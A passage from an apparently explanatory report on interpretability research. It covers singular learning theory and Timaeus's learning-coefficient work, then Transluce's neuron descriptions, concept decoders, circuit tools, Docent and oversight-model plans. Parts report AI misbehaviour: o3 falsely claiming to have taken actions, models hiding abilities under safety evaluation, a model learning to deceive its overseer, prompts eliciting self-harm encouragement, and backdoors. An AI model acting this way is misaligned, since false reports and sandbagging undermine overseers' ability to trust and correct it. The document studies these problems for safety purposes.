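A tiny network with two parameters, a and b, might multiply its input by a and then by b. If the correct multiplier is 6, the parameters could be a = 2 and b = 3, a = 1 and b = 6, or a = 12 and b = 0.5. No amount of data can show which setting is the true one, because they all give the same output for every input.

Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are regular, meaning that each setting of the parameters gives different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks typically fail both. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe how singular models learn.

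The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. It measures how degenerate a solution is, which roughly means how much freedom there is to change the parameters without making the model worse. More freedom gives a lower λ. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole class of models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a single trained network, as the local learning coefficient (LLC).

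To define it, start at a setting where the loss is as low as it gets nearby. Allow the loss to rise by a small amount, ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of all the nearby settings that stay within this limit. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The LLC is the exponent, so it shows how quickly the volume disappears as the limit tightens.

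If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2 × ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2 × ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴.

A solution with more room is simpler, in the sense that it takes less information to specify. Each time we halve ε, we need about λ more bits to specify a good enough setting, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. A steeper loss such as 100w² still has λ = 1/2, because the 100 changes only the constant c.

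A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ. If a model's loss is the sum of the squares of its d parameters, then λ = d/2. The LLC is therefore something like half the number of parameters the model is really using.

### Why a network might learn in stages

The theory's main result, Watanabe's free-energy formula, describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. For a solution with average loss L, after n training examples, the free energy is roughly

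F ≈ nL + λ log n

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible settings and updates it with each example. It puts most of its belief in the region with the lowest F. The first term of F grows much faster than the second as examples accumulate, so simplicity matters most when there is little data.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. After 1,000 examples, F is about 569 for the simple solution and 628 for the complicated one, so most of the learner's belief is in the simple one. After 100,000 examples, F is about 50,115 and 49,230, so most of the belief is in the complicated one. The two values are equal at about 9,100 examples. Because belief depends exponentially on F, it shifts quite suddenly around that point, which is a phase transition in the theory's sense.

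Companies instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which keeps a single setting of the parameters and repeatedly nudges it towards a lower loss. In July 2023, three months before Timaeus launched, the researchers behind its programme conjectured in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that most of the sudden changes people had seen during training were nevertheless phase transitions in Watanabe's sense.

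If they were right, nobody would have to understand a finished network all at once. Researchers could find each transition, identify what had formed, and explain the network piece by piece, much as biologists explain an animal by following how the embryo develops. In the best case, a developer could stop training when something dangerous began to form.

The same document set out four ways the idea could fail. Most of the important structures might form gradually, so that transitions explained only a few of them. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the ones that mattered. Each transition might involve most of the network, making it as hard to understand as the whole network. Or researchers might understand many separate structures but be unable to combine them into an account of the finished model.

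The plan was to spend six months collecting and analysing examples, after which it should be clear whether the approach "has legs". This was more than most research programmes commit to in advance, but the plan set no thresholds, such as what share of a network's structure would have to form gradually for the programme to count as a failure.

### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC by moving the parameters around slightly and seeing how much worse the network got:

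estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

where β = 1/log n. To get the average, a program starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. If the loss hardly rises despite the noise, the solution has a lot of room around it and λ is low.

The formula gives the right answers in the one-parameter case. If we ignore the pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

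A harder test used deep linear networks, which have many layers but can only multiply and add. They are useless as AI systems, but mathematicians have worked out their true learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters.

They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, but the estimated LLC still differed between them. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, which all tend to make networks generalise better, gave lower LLCs and higher accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, though, so these estimates are useful only for comparing runs.

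### Stages in small transformers

The most important early test was on a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the model's LLC at many points during training and divided training into stages using plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. It then used separate measurements to see what the model had learned in each stage.

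| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow each other token |
| 900 to 6,500 | It started using word position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token started to develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using patterns from earlier in the text |
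| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

They did the same with a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to always guess near zero, which is the best guess that doesn't use the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use them. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell sharply. Again, nothing significant seemed to happen in the fifth stage.

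So eight of the ten stages matched a change that the researchers could identify. Standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature didn't show clear boundaries in the second model, so the LLC provided information that those measures didn't. The researchers also didn't need to know what they were looking for to use the LLC. Induction heads are easy to track directly, but only for someone who already suspects that they will form.

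Hoogland and colleagues hadn't shown that changes in degeneracy caused the changes in structure. They expected only large changes, such as learning to use earlier text, to produce separate plateaus. The theory's standard examples involve a rising LLC, so they couldn't fully account for the stages in which it fell. The formula does allow the LLC to fall if the loss stays the same, because a simpler solution with equal loss has a lower free energy.

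These experiments also help explain why Redwood's disappointing results needn't have worried Timaeus much. Redwood's first account of induction heads had scored poorly, but Hoogland and colleagues didn't need a better one. They were trying to show when the heads formed, and they could get that right without fully understanding what the heads do.

### From whole networks to their parts

A single number for a whole network can't show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang, Hoogland and three colleagues went back to the two-layer language model and estimated the LLC of each attention head separately by varying only that head's parameters. The heads' LLCs were similar early in training and then diverged. By the end, heads that had memorised many short phrases had higher LLCs than heads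 that followed simple rules, such as induction heads and heads that matched brackets.

The researchers also measured the loss on different data and found that some induction heads had partly specialised in computer code. The refined LLC thus gave some information about where structure was and what it was for, but the researchers still needed other methods to learn what the heads did.

A susceptibility measures how part of a network would respond to a slight shift in the training data, such as a little more legal text or a little less code. Two tokens that produce similar responses across the network probably involve the same internal structure, so researchers can group tokens by their responses. The approach is called spectroscopy, after the way chemists identify a substance by how it responds to light.

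*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied this to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 interpretable clusters. Some reflected general features of language and others quirks of the dataset. Of these clusters, 50.8 per cent matched features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is encouraging because the two methods work so differently, although Bushnaq's doubts about SAE features apply here too. The unmatched clusters could be new discoveries or artefacts. The clusters also held together when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

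Interpretations of a language model can't be checked against a known correct description of how it works, so *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) examined Turing machines instead. These are simple idealised computers, and the researchers knew the exact program of each one they studied. They established several cases in which a machine's internal structure was encoded in the shape of the loss around it. The theory's supporters believe the same is true of neural networks.

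A related tool, the Bayesian influence function, estimates how much a training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The program moves the parameters around as it does for the LLC, and researchers check whether the loss on the training example and the loss on the behaviour rise and fall together. If they do, the example and the behaviour probably depend on the same parts of the network.

Susceptibilities may also help researchers control what a network learns. If they know how a network's structure responds to changes in the data, they can try to work backwards from the structure they want to the data that would produce it, which Timaeus calls patterning. In Timaeus's example, a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, may learn to favour a particular format over a good answer. Researchers would use patterning to adjust the reward model's training data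 to prevent this.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

AI companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards, but Watanabe's formula is about predicting data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible. The proof covers an idealised Bayesian learner and requires some conditions on the environment, which hold, for instance, if actions have predictable results and the network can represent the best strategy.

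The formula led them to expect an agent to start with a simple, poor strategy and move in jumps to more complicated, better ones. They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. A neural network with 15 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) controlled the mouse. In one version, the cheese was in the top-left corner about a third of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any square.

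At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. They had to estimate the LLC, but the estimates for the first phase were fairly consistent over 25 runs, at 28.4 ± 5.7. In the last phase, the LLC slowly fell in every run even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, apparently because the network was finding a simpler way to do the same thing.

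The middle phase is the most relevant to safety. A mouse that just heads for the corner will do well if the cheese is usually there, and its mistake becomes obvious only when the cheese is somewhere else. Developers worry that AI systems will learn a similar shortcut instead of the intended goal. The experiment shows that the LLC can track changes in strategy in a toy problem, but the mouse's strategy could be identified without estimating the LLC.

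### How the programme widened

When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest criticism it knew of its approach was that nobody had shown how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. Finding out was one of its top priorities.

Four months later, Timaeus said it had become "substantially more confident". Researchers could estimate the LLC accurately in large linear networks, a toy model had shown clear phase transitions, and the small transformers had gone through stages that the loss alone didn't reveal. Timaeus now expected that enough of the important structure formed in stages, though it didn't think all structure did.

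But Timaeus had also started calling the transitions in the small transformers developmental stages, because some of them took many training steps. This was reasonable in one way, since the theory doesn't predict how many steps a transition should take, but it also made the programme harder to refute. One of the original worries was that structure would form gradually with nothing to mark the change, and now a change lasting thousands of steps could count as a stage as long as there was a plateau at each end.

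The evidence on the other three possible failures was mixed. Training had divided into a manageable number of stages, and the refined LLC later linked some changes to particular heads. But the models were very small, and nobody had combined the stages into a full account of even one model. Timaeus had good reason to continue, but it hadn't ruled out most of the possible failures.

Timaeus also missed some of its own deadlines. In February 2024, it expected to know by mid-year whether its tools could discover and analyse circuits automatically. A year later, it still expected new circuit-discovery methods, but now during 2025.

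By then Timaeus's aims had grown. Its executive director said in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his students were concentrating on theory while Timaeus tried to get the tools working on the largest models as quickly as possible. In February 2025, Timaeus divided its work on language models into "reading", which meant interpretability, and "writing", which meant choosing training data so that a model developed the right internal structure from the start.

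It also acknowledged that people could use singular learning theory for interpretability without studying development at all. In early 2025, Timaeus's job advertisements listed developmental interpretability of language models first among its research areas, but a year later they listed only spectroscopy and patterning.

Timaeus held on to the mathematics more firmly than to its original idea about phase transitions. This made it easier to stay with interpretability, because when one use of the theory was slow to produce results, its researchers could move to another and keep the tools and expertise they had built.

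### Are the estimates reliable?

Hoogland and colleagues showed three common ways that badly chosen settings can ruin the estimator's result. The steps can be so large that the estimate explodes, or so small that it never settles. If the pull towards the starting point is too weak, the program can move to a better solution and measure the area around that one instead. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which applied the LLC to models that sort numbers, similarly describes how the program has to explore the whole valley around a solution without entering the next one.

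A more basic problem is that the LLC is defined only at a low point of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator throughout training, when a network usually isn't at one. They got stable estimates by strengthening the pull. That stability is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates measure the quantity defined in the theory.

Computing time was another concern. Following the 3-million-parameter model through training took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, although later runs with fewer samples took about two hours each on Google's specialised chips. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different way to measure volume, partly because the usual LLC estimators need many passes through the data to converge.

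Timaeus replies that the problem turned out to be much less severe than it had feared. In its February 2025 review, it reported that it had estimated the LLC in models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even for large models. Better ways of adjusting the step size had also made the estimates less sensitive to the settings.

Timaeus didn't name the models, so the largest scale it has reported is "billions of parameters". The 1.4-billion-parameter model in the spectroscopy work is a more definite example. Twenty billion parameters was still a target in January 2026, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger than that.

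LLC estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The best test against known values is still on deep linear networks, which lack the features that make real networks hard to understand. Such errors may not matter much for finding stages, because a plateau will show up even if every estimate is 20 per cent too high. They would matter more if a developer wanted to use a particular LLC value as evidence that a model was safe.

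### Does the theory apply to real training?

A reviewer who admired the programme pointed out in a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that the theory was missing two important pieces. It describes ideal Bayesian learning, which takes far too much computation to carry out, rather than the method people use. It also applies to singular models in general, so it doesn't explain why some designs, such as transformers, work so much better than others.

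When Timaeus launched, another commenter raised a related doubt, that a sudden drop in the loss curve might look like a phase transition but have some other cause. A member of the project replied that phase transitions in Watanabe's sense were not yet established in realistic networks. But the theory predicts that the LLC should be higher after the drop than before it, and researchers can test this.

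Both kinds of learning also depend on the same loss landscape, so it would be surprising if they had nothing in common. In the experiments on transformers and the mouse, the LLC did rise at many of the transitions, which supports this but is only evidence of a resemblance. In the November 2026 version of their paper, more than three years after the original conjecture, Elliott and colleagues described the exact relationship between the Bayesian theory and ordinary training as an open problem.

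Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and informally advises Timaeus, had a more general reason for caution. Commenting on a funding proposal in 2024, he praised the team but said he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks end up explaining little, so he wanted stronger evidence than usual. One such theory was the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a much simpler kind of model. He also expected Timaeus to notice if it had reached a dead end and move on.

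### What use has anyone made of it?

That funding proposal, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, is a good test of practical value because it named four projects in advance. Hoogland reported on them in August 2026, after Timaeus had received only part of the funding it requested and changed some of its priorities.

The first project was a planned evaluation of how a model reached its answers, for instance by memorising or by understanding. Timaeus worked on this with the UK AI Security Institute but never published the main study, because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas. Some of the remaining work went into a paper on how far models can be compressed. The second project was a backdoor detector. Timaeus didn't build it, but someone else found backdoors using the Bayesian influence function.

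The third project, on why training might hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, led to a position paper and then to the work on patterning, which appeared at ICML in 2026. Timaeus never started the fourth project, on jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples, but it studied related questions in another paper.

These results are modest, especially since Timaeus had hoped in February 2025 to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for the most advanced models within six to twelve months. Timaeus argued that the basic science had to come first. There was little point in using the LLC to judge safety training before anyone knew whether the LLC worked in a language model. The backdoor result is also some evidence that the tools can be useful, although others produced it.

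Researchers outside the original group have also started to pay attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, includes a step-by-step explanation of the LLC. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) had support from the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency and several companies. This academic interest makes it less likely that the programme depends entirely on one team's enthusiasm, though it isn't evidence of practical use.

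Timaeus's leaders seem to accept much of the criticism. When they helped found Resolution, they and their co-founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies train the largest models. They blamed this partly on size, because small groups can't afford enough engineering. They also expected AI systems to do a growing share of the research.

They also described a limit that better engineering wouldn't remove. Singular learning theory might identify the "knobs" that control what a model learns, such as the best moment in training to intervene, but it can't determine where to set them. They are counting on Resolution's work on scalable oversight for that. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them.

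## Is Transluce still an interpretability organisation?

Transluce has worked on its own version of scalable oversight from the start. In its founding letter of October 2024, it proposed using AI to explain AI, because people can't read millions of activations or try every possible prompt. It also promised to release its tools openly so that outsiders could check them.

The lab published three tools with the letter, two for studying models' internals and one for studying their behaviour. Its founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, planned to combine them so that a user could search for cases in which "features related to deception are firing internally but are not present in the output."

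Transluce still does interpretability research, but most of what it has published in 2026 is about how models behave. The lab may have broadened its research programme, or it may be gradually leaving interpretability, as Apollo did.

### Describing neurons automatically

Transluce's first interpretability tool generates a short description of what activates each neuron. Writing these by hand would take far too long because models have so many neurons. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 2.3 million, according to Steinhardt's January 2026 essay *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*.

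The tool collects passages that strongly activate a neuron, and a language model proposes descriptions of what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, then uses each description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

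Suppose a neuron's real activations on the words "dollar", "river", "rupee" and "tax" are 1, 0, 8 and 0. Given the description "mentions of rupees", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 9 and 0, which gives a score of 0.99. Given "mentions of money", it might predict 9, 0, 9 and 6, and the score falls to 0.55. The second description fits "rupee", the word that activates the neuron most, but it's too broad.

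Transluce used these scores to choose the best descriptions and trained a specialised model to write more like them. The model, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt rated the descriptions as equal to or slightly better than human-written ones.

The simulator is a language model, so a description can score higher because it is easy for the simulator to use. When a reader of the January essay raised a similar worry, Steinhardt replied that this was probably happening to some extent, but that the higher-scoring descriptions had also looked better when the team checked some by hand.

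A good score also shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the model's answer. To test that effect, a user has to change the neuron's activation, which Transluce made possible in Monitor, the interface used in the "berry" experiment. The reader who corrected Llama's count of the letter r thought the fix resembled one for another common mistake, ranking 9.11 above 9.8, which Transluce had also investigated using its neuron descriptions. But a few successful repairs don't show how often suppressing a group of neurons suspected of causing a mistake works, or how often rewording the prompt would have worked as well.

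### Training a model to read activations

Even with good descriptions of neurons, a person still has to work out what a set of active neurons means for the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained a system called the predictive concept decoder to automate this step too. Its encoder turns the studied model's activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder uses the list to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the model represents its user as a woman.

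The encoder never sees the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit it. The decoder never sees the original activations, so everything it learns about them has to pass through the list. For each token, the encoder computes

a′ = E × TopK(W × a + b)

where a is the list of 4,096 activations at one layer. Multiplying by W and adding an adjustment, b, gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 strongest and sets the others to zero, and E turns the result into numbers that the decoder can read.

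Nobody has a large collection of correct answers about what activations mean, so the team first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. They cut 48-token passages into three equal pieces. Llama 3.1 8B read the first two pieces, and the encoder compressed its activations on the second piece into concepts. The decoder then had to predict each token of the third piece from only the concepts and the tokens before it in that piece. Afterwards, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users, such as whether they had a job.

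With fewer than 36 million tokens of training data, the encoder's concepts scored higher on Transluce's description test than features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs that could use 50 features per token scored higher, and the encoder's progress began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Allowing the encoder more concepts didn't help in early experiments.

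In a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts also stopped appearing in the list for any token. The team added a penalty that pushed inactive concepts towards activations they almost matched, which kept more than 90 per cent of concepts in use.

The decoder did better against its baseline. The team trained it on 78 attributes of users and tested it on two others, gender and age. They compared it with LatentQA, a similar method that gives the decoder all the activations from a layer instead of a list of concepts. The two methods were about equally accurate once the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens. When the team replaced the encoder with their best SAE, the decoder did poorly. So reducing the activations to a list of concepts had little effect on accuracy in this task, as long as the encoder and decoder trained together, but it lowered performance on some more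 complicated tasks.

But the list isn't always easy to interpret. In one example, the question for the decoder was whether Llama assumed a user was male. The relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis, which look like clues about gender mainly to someone who already knows the question.

The most interesting results were about things Llama didn't report. When it refused a harmful request, it usually said it was concerned for the user's safety. The decoder instead gave legal liability as the reason, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues describe using the decoder this way as speculative. A researcher could test whether liability affected the refusals by suppressing those concepts and seeing whether Llama refused less often.

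Other researchers have found serious problems with a close relative of this method. Anthropic's *activation oracles* introduces the activation oracle, a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many of their apparent successes were just paraphrases of the text near an activation, which the oracles had learned to recover.

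Concept decoders could have the same weakness, because they also learn mostly by predicting nearby text. The published examples of the gender test partly address this, because the decoder received activations only from the user's question, which didn't mention gender. But the clue to the user's gender still appeared earlier in the prompt, in a separate system message. A harder test would be to detect something that appeared nowhere in the text, such as a plan the model had made but not expressed.

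In August 2026, Transluce published a report on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters, over a hundred times the size of the Llama model that Huang and colleagues studied. This makes the approach more relevant to the models companies sell, though the critics mainly complained about the quality of the answers.

### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

A concept decoder can predict what a model will do without tracing the computation that produces the behaviour. Transluce has also worked on tracing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which the lab first posted in November 2025, argues for building circuits out of ordinary neurons.

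Many researchers use transcoders instead of neurons. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, and imitate one layer of a network using features that are easier to name. In a comment on Transluce's fundraising page, Nanda credited the lab with arguing that circuit finding works without "fancy things like transcoders". Using neurons avoids the risk that a feature belongs to the extra tool and not to the network, which Bushnaq worried about with SAEs, but single neurons are harder to interpret.

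*ADAG* (Arora et al., 2026) describes a software library that deals with this by grouping neurons. Given the prompt "The capital of the country containing Lyon is", the software adds up a model's scores for its most likely next tokens, then works backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the total. It discards neurons below a threshold and draws a graph that connects the words of the prompt to the possible answers through the remaining neurons.

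The software then calculates a profile of each neuron's contributions, sorts the neurons into groups, and writes a description of each group. If the model first identifies France as the country Lyon is in and then retrieves the capital of France, one of the groups should represent France.

Other researchers have already used the library in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) to compare neurons with transcoder features on 100 prompts about capitals, in a Google model with about two billion parameters. They kept the 150 most important neurons for each prompt, which suggests why grouping neurons is useful even when the answer is a single word. They also had to describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because the two can mean different things. Transcoder features don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

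These graphs are still hypotheses about how the model works. Redwood's experience with the circuit for finding the recipient of an action suggests that a plausible set of parts can leave out a lot, and automatic descriptions make it easier to produce many plausible accounts. Automation also reduces the work each attempt takes, because a researcher with this kind of software can look at 100 prompts and see where an account fails.

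### Work on behaviour alone

Transluce's most widely used tool, Docent, helps people find patterns in the transcripts of AI agents rather than looking inside the models. By late 2025, Transluce counted more than 25 organisations among its users, including Redwood and Apollo.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is a good example. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points lower on it than the older GPT-5 Codex. The Docent team reran the test, found an 11.4-point gap, and used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks.

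They found a likely explanation in less than an hour. The newer model ran out of time on 49 per cent of its attempts, against 29 per cent for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored seven points higher. Someone studying activations could have spent a long time trying to find out why the newer model had lost an ability, when it hadn't lost one.

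Transluce's investigator agents look for bad behaviour that hasn't happened yet. An investigator is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that make another model behave in a particular way. A judge, usually also a language model, scores the results. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every attempt fails and the investigator has little to learn from. Transluce therefore developed the propensity bound, which estimates a minimum for how often and how strongly a model shows the behaviour. It rewards the investigator for getting closer to producing the behaviour, even before it succeeds.

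Transluce tested models including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek in this way, according to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education company that advertises jobs at the lab. The investigators found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Steinhardt wrote in his January essay that the search covered more than 40 million tokens.

Transluce also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before its release in April 2025. It found that o3 often produced false claims that it had taken certain actions. Transluce says its report got more attention on social media than OpenAI's announcement of the model.

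Behavioural tools have a practical advantage for an outside lab because they work on models whose internals are secret. When Transluce launched, a commenter asked how its tools could work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since nobody outside the companies could download those models. Investigators and transcript readers can work on them, but Monitor needs access to the activations. A lab that wants to test the most capable models therefore has a reason to favour behavioural work, even if it thinks interpretability is just as valuable.

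### Interpretability as part of oversight

Steinhardt says Transluce combines these projects because they have a similar structure. It may be hard to find a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malicious software, but it's easy to check whether a given prompt does so. Similarly, the cause of a behaviour inside a network may be hard to find, but researchers can test a proposed cause by changing that part of the network. In both cases, they can generate problems with checkable answers and train an AI system on them.

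In the January essay, he arranges oversight in a table. The columns are three questions: what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. The rows are three kinds of evidence: a model's behaviour, its internal representations, and its training data. Interpretability takes up the row for internal representations, which includes neuron descriptions, concept decoders and automatic circuit discovery. Success means helping a person predict what the model will do.

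Transluce turned this into a detailed plan in July. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one large model on the results of a huge number of experiments on other models. Each experiment is a short program. One might give a model the same kind of coding task with and without a label identifying it as a safety evaluation, have a judge rate the answers from 0 to 10, and check whether the label lowers the average rating by more than 1.5 points.

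The oversight model has to predict some of a program's results from the others. For example, given that the gap was larger than 1.5, it has to predict which kind of task produced it. This amounts to predicting when a model is likely to hide its abilities. Steinhardt wants about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion examples in total. Running the programs provides the correct answers, so people don't have to label the examples.

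Some of the experiments would use a model's internals. A program can read activations, or replace or add to them and record what changes. Steinhardt's example comes from a published method for controlling flattery. The program calculates the average difference between a model's activations when it agrees with a user's false belief and when it corrects the user, and the oversight model has to predict that difference.

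But most of the questions in the plan don't require interpretability. The first four programs Steinhardt works through look for hidden abilities, hidden goals and different treatment of different users just by sending prompts to a model and judging its replies. An oversight model trained only on behaviour could still attempt all four. The plan includes interpretability but doesn't assume it will work better than simpler methods.

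One reader of the January essay also pointed out that if companies train a model to satisfy an overseer, the model may learn to deceive it, even if the overseer judges its work better than any person could. Using the overseer only for audits would reduce this risk but make the overseer less useful. Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a deceptive model. He was less worried about the overseer becoming deceptive, because it could be much smaller than the models it checked.

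### Is Transluce drifting towards evaluation?

Transluce's descriptions of itself have moved towards evaluation. In 2024, it said it was building technology "for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest". Its undated Hugging Face page gives its mission as advancing an industry standard for responsible AI deployment. By late 2025, when it was raising money, it wanted to ensure that oversight kept up with AI's capabilities. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, says the organisation is dedicated to independent and trustworthy evaluations of AI systems.

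The change is smaller than it looks, because an independence policy for evaluators will naturally emphasise evaluation, and the lab's first letter already included a plan to help companies and governments assess models. Still, someone who knew Transluce only from its recent statements might not guess that it studied neurons.

Transluce's publications give a similar impression. The *Research* list on its website includes 26 research posts up to early November 2026, two news items and its founding letter. The posts come under three headings: evaluations, incident investigations, and training models for oversight. All the interpretability work is under the last of these. Judging by their titles and subjects, the posts divide as follows.

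| Year | Reading model internals | Other work on oversight models | Evaluations | Incident investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2026, to early November | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Four of seven posts in 2025 were mainly about model internals, compared with one of 16 in 2026. Part of the change comes from five new incident investigations, which track AI agents misbehaving on the public internet. Three of the five are from a volunteer blog. Without them all, the 2026 figure is one of 11. Two of the other posts are Steinhardt's essay and plan, which both include interpretability but aren't mainly about it.

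Counts this small can mislead. Transluce published all four of its 2025 posts on internals between 11 November and 18 December, its most productive period, after more than a year without one. Anyone who made the same table in October 2025 would have seen three evaluations in a row and might have concluded that the lab had given up interpretability. The list also leaves out ADAG.

The lab's recruitment is more evenly divided. It has advertised for someone to evaluate model behaviour and for people to join the Oversight Foundations team, which is responsible for Steinhardt's plan. At MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Transluce's mentors offered projects on interpretability and on finding unwanted behaviour, as well as two kinds of work on transcripts. The lab's budget proposal in late 2025 put 60 per cent of new money into expanding its existing research and 15 per cent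 into applying its methods to new models and urgent risks. The 60 per cent covered research on both internals and behaviour, so it's unclear how much interpretability would get.

The strongest evidence of drift is the kind of access Transluce is now seeking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November, describes a six-week project inside OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce staff will review some of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems. They will see models' raw written reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documents, but the published terms don't mention activations.

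The pilot is a rare chance to examine a leading company's models from the inside, but the work will be almost entirely about behaviour and tests of behaviour. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. The focus on behaviour may therefore reflect what OpenAI would allow more than what Transluce wanted. Either way, Transluce is building expertise in work that doesn't need interpretability. Its *Governance* shows it moving in the same direction outside the pilot. Transluce founded and chairs a forum of independent evaluators, which published an open letter in September asking all the leading AI companies to let evaluators work inside them.

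Transluce resembles Apollo, which also called itself an evaluation organisation before its interpretability programme ended. But Apollo's interpretability team had its own leader and method, so the rest of the organisation could continue evaluations without it. At Transluce, the chief executive wrote the plan that contains the interpretability work, and that plan would train a single model using experiments on both behaviour and activations.

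The first reading therefore fits Transluce's research better, while the second fits its public work. Under the rule for sorting the six organisations, Transluce is still a stayer because it has a team and recent publications on model internals. The margin is narrower than in 2025 because it no longer has a programme named interpretability.

Because of how Transluce combines the two kinds of work, it could also leave interpretability without announcing a decision. Steinhardt plans to start with a few separate tasks, such as predicting behaviour, finding prompts that cause a behaviour, predicting activations, and working out prompts from activations. The next stage is to train on about 100 tasks together and see whether that improves performance on the original ones. Transluce will have a strong reason to keep studying internals if training on activations makes the oversight model better at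 finding dangerous behaviour, but if training on behaviour alone works just as well, it will have the same reason to stop that Redwood had in 2023.

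## How did EleutherAI come to interpretability?

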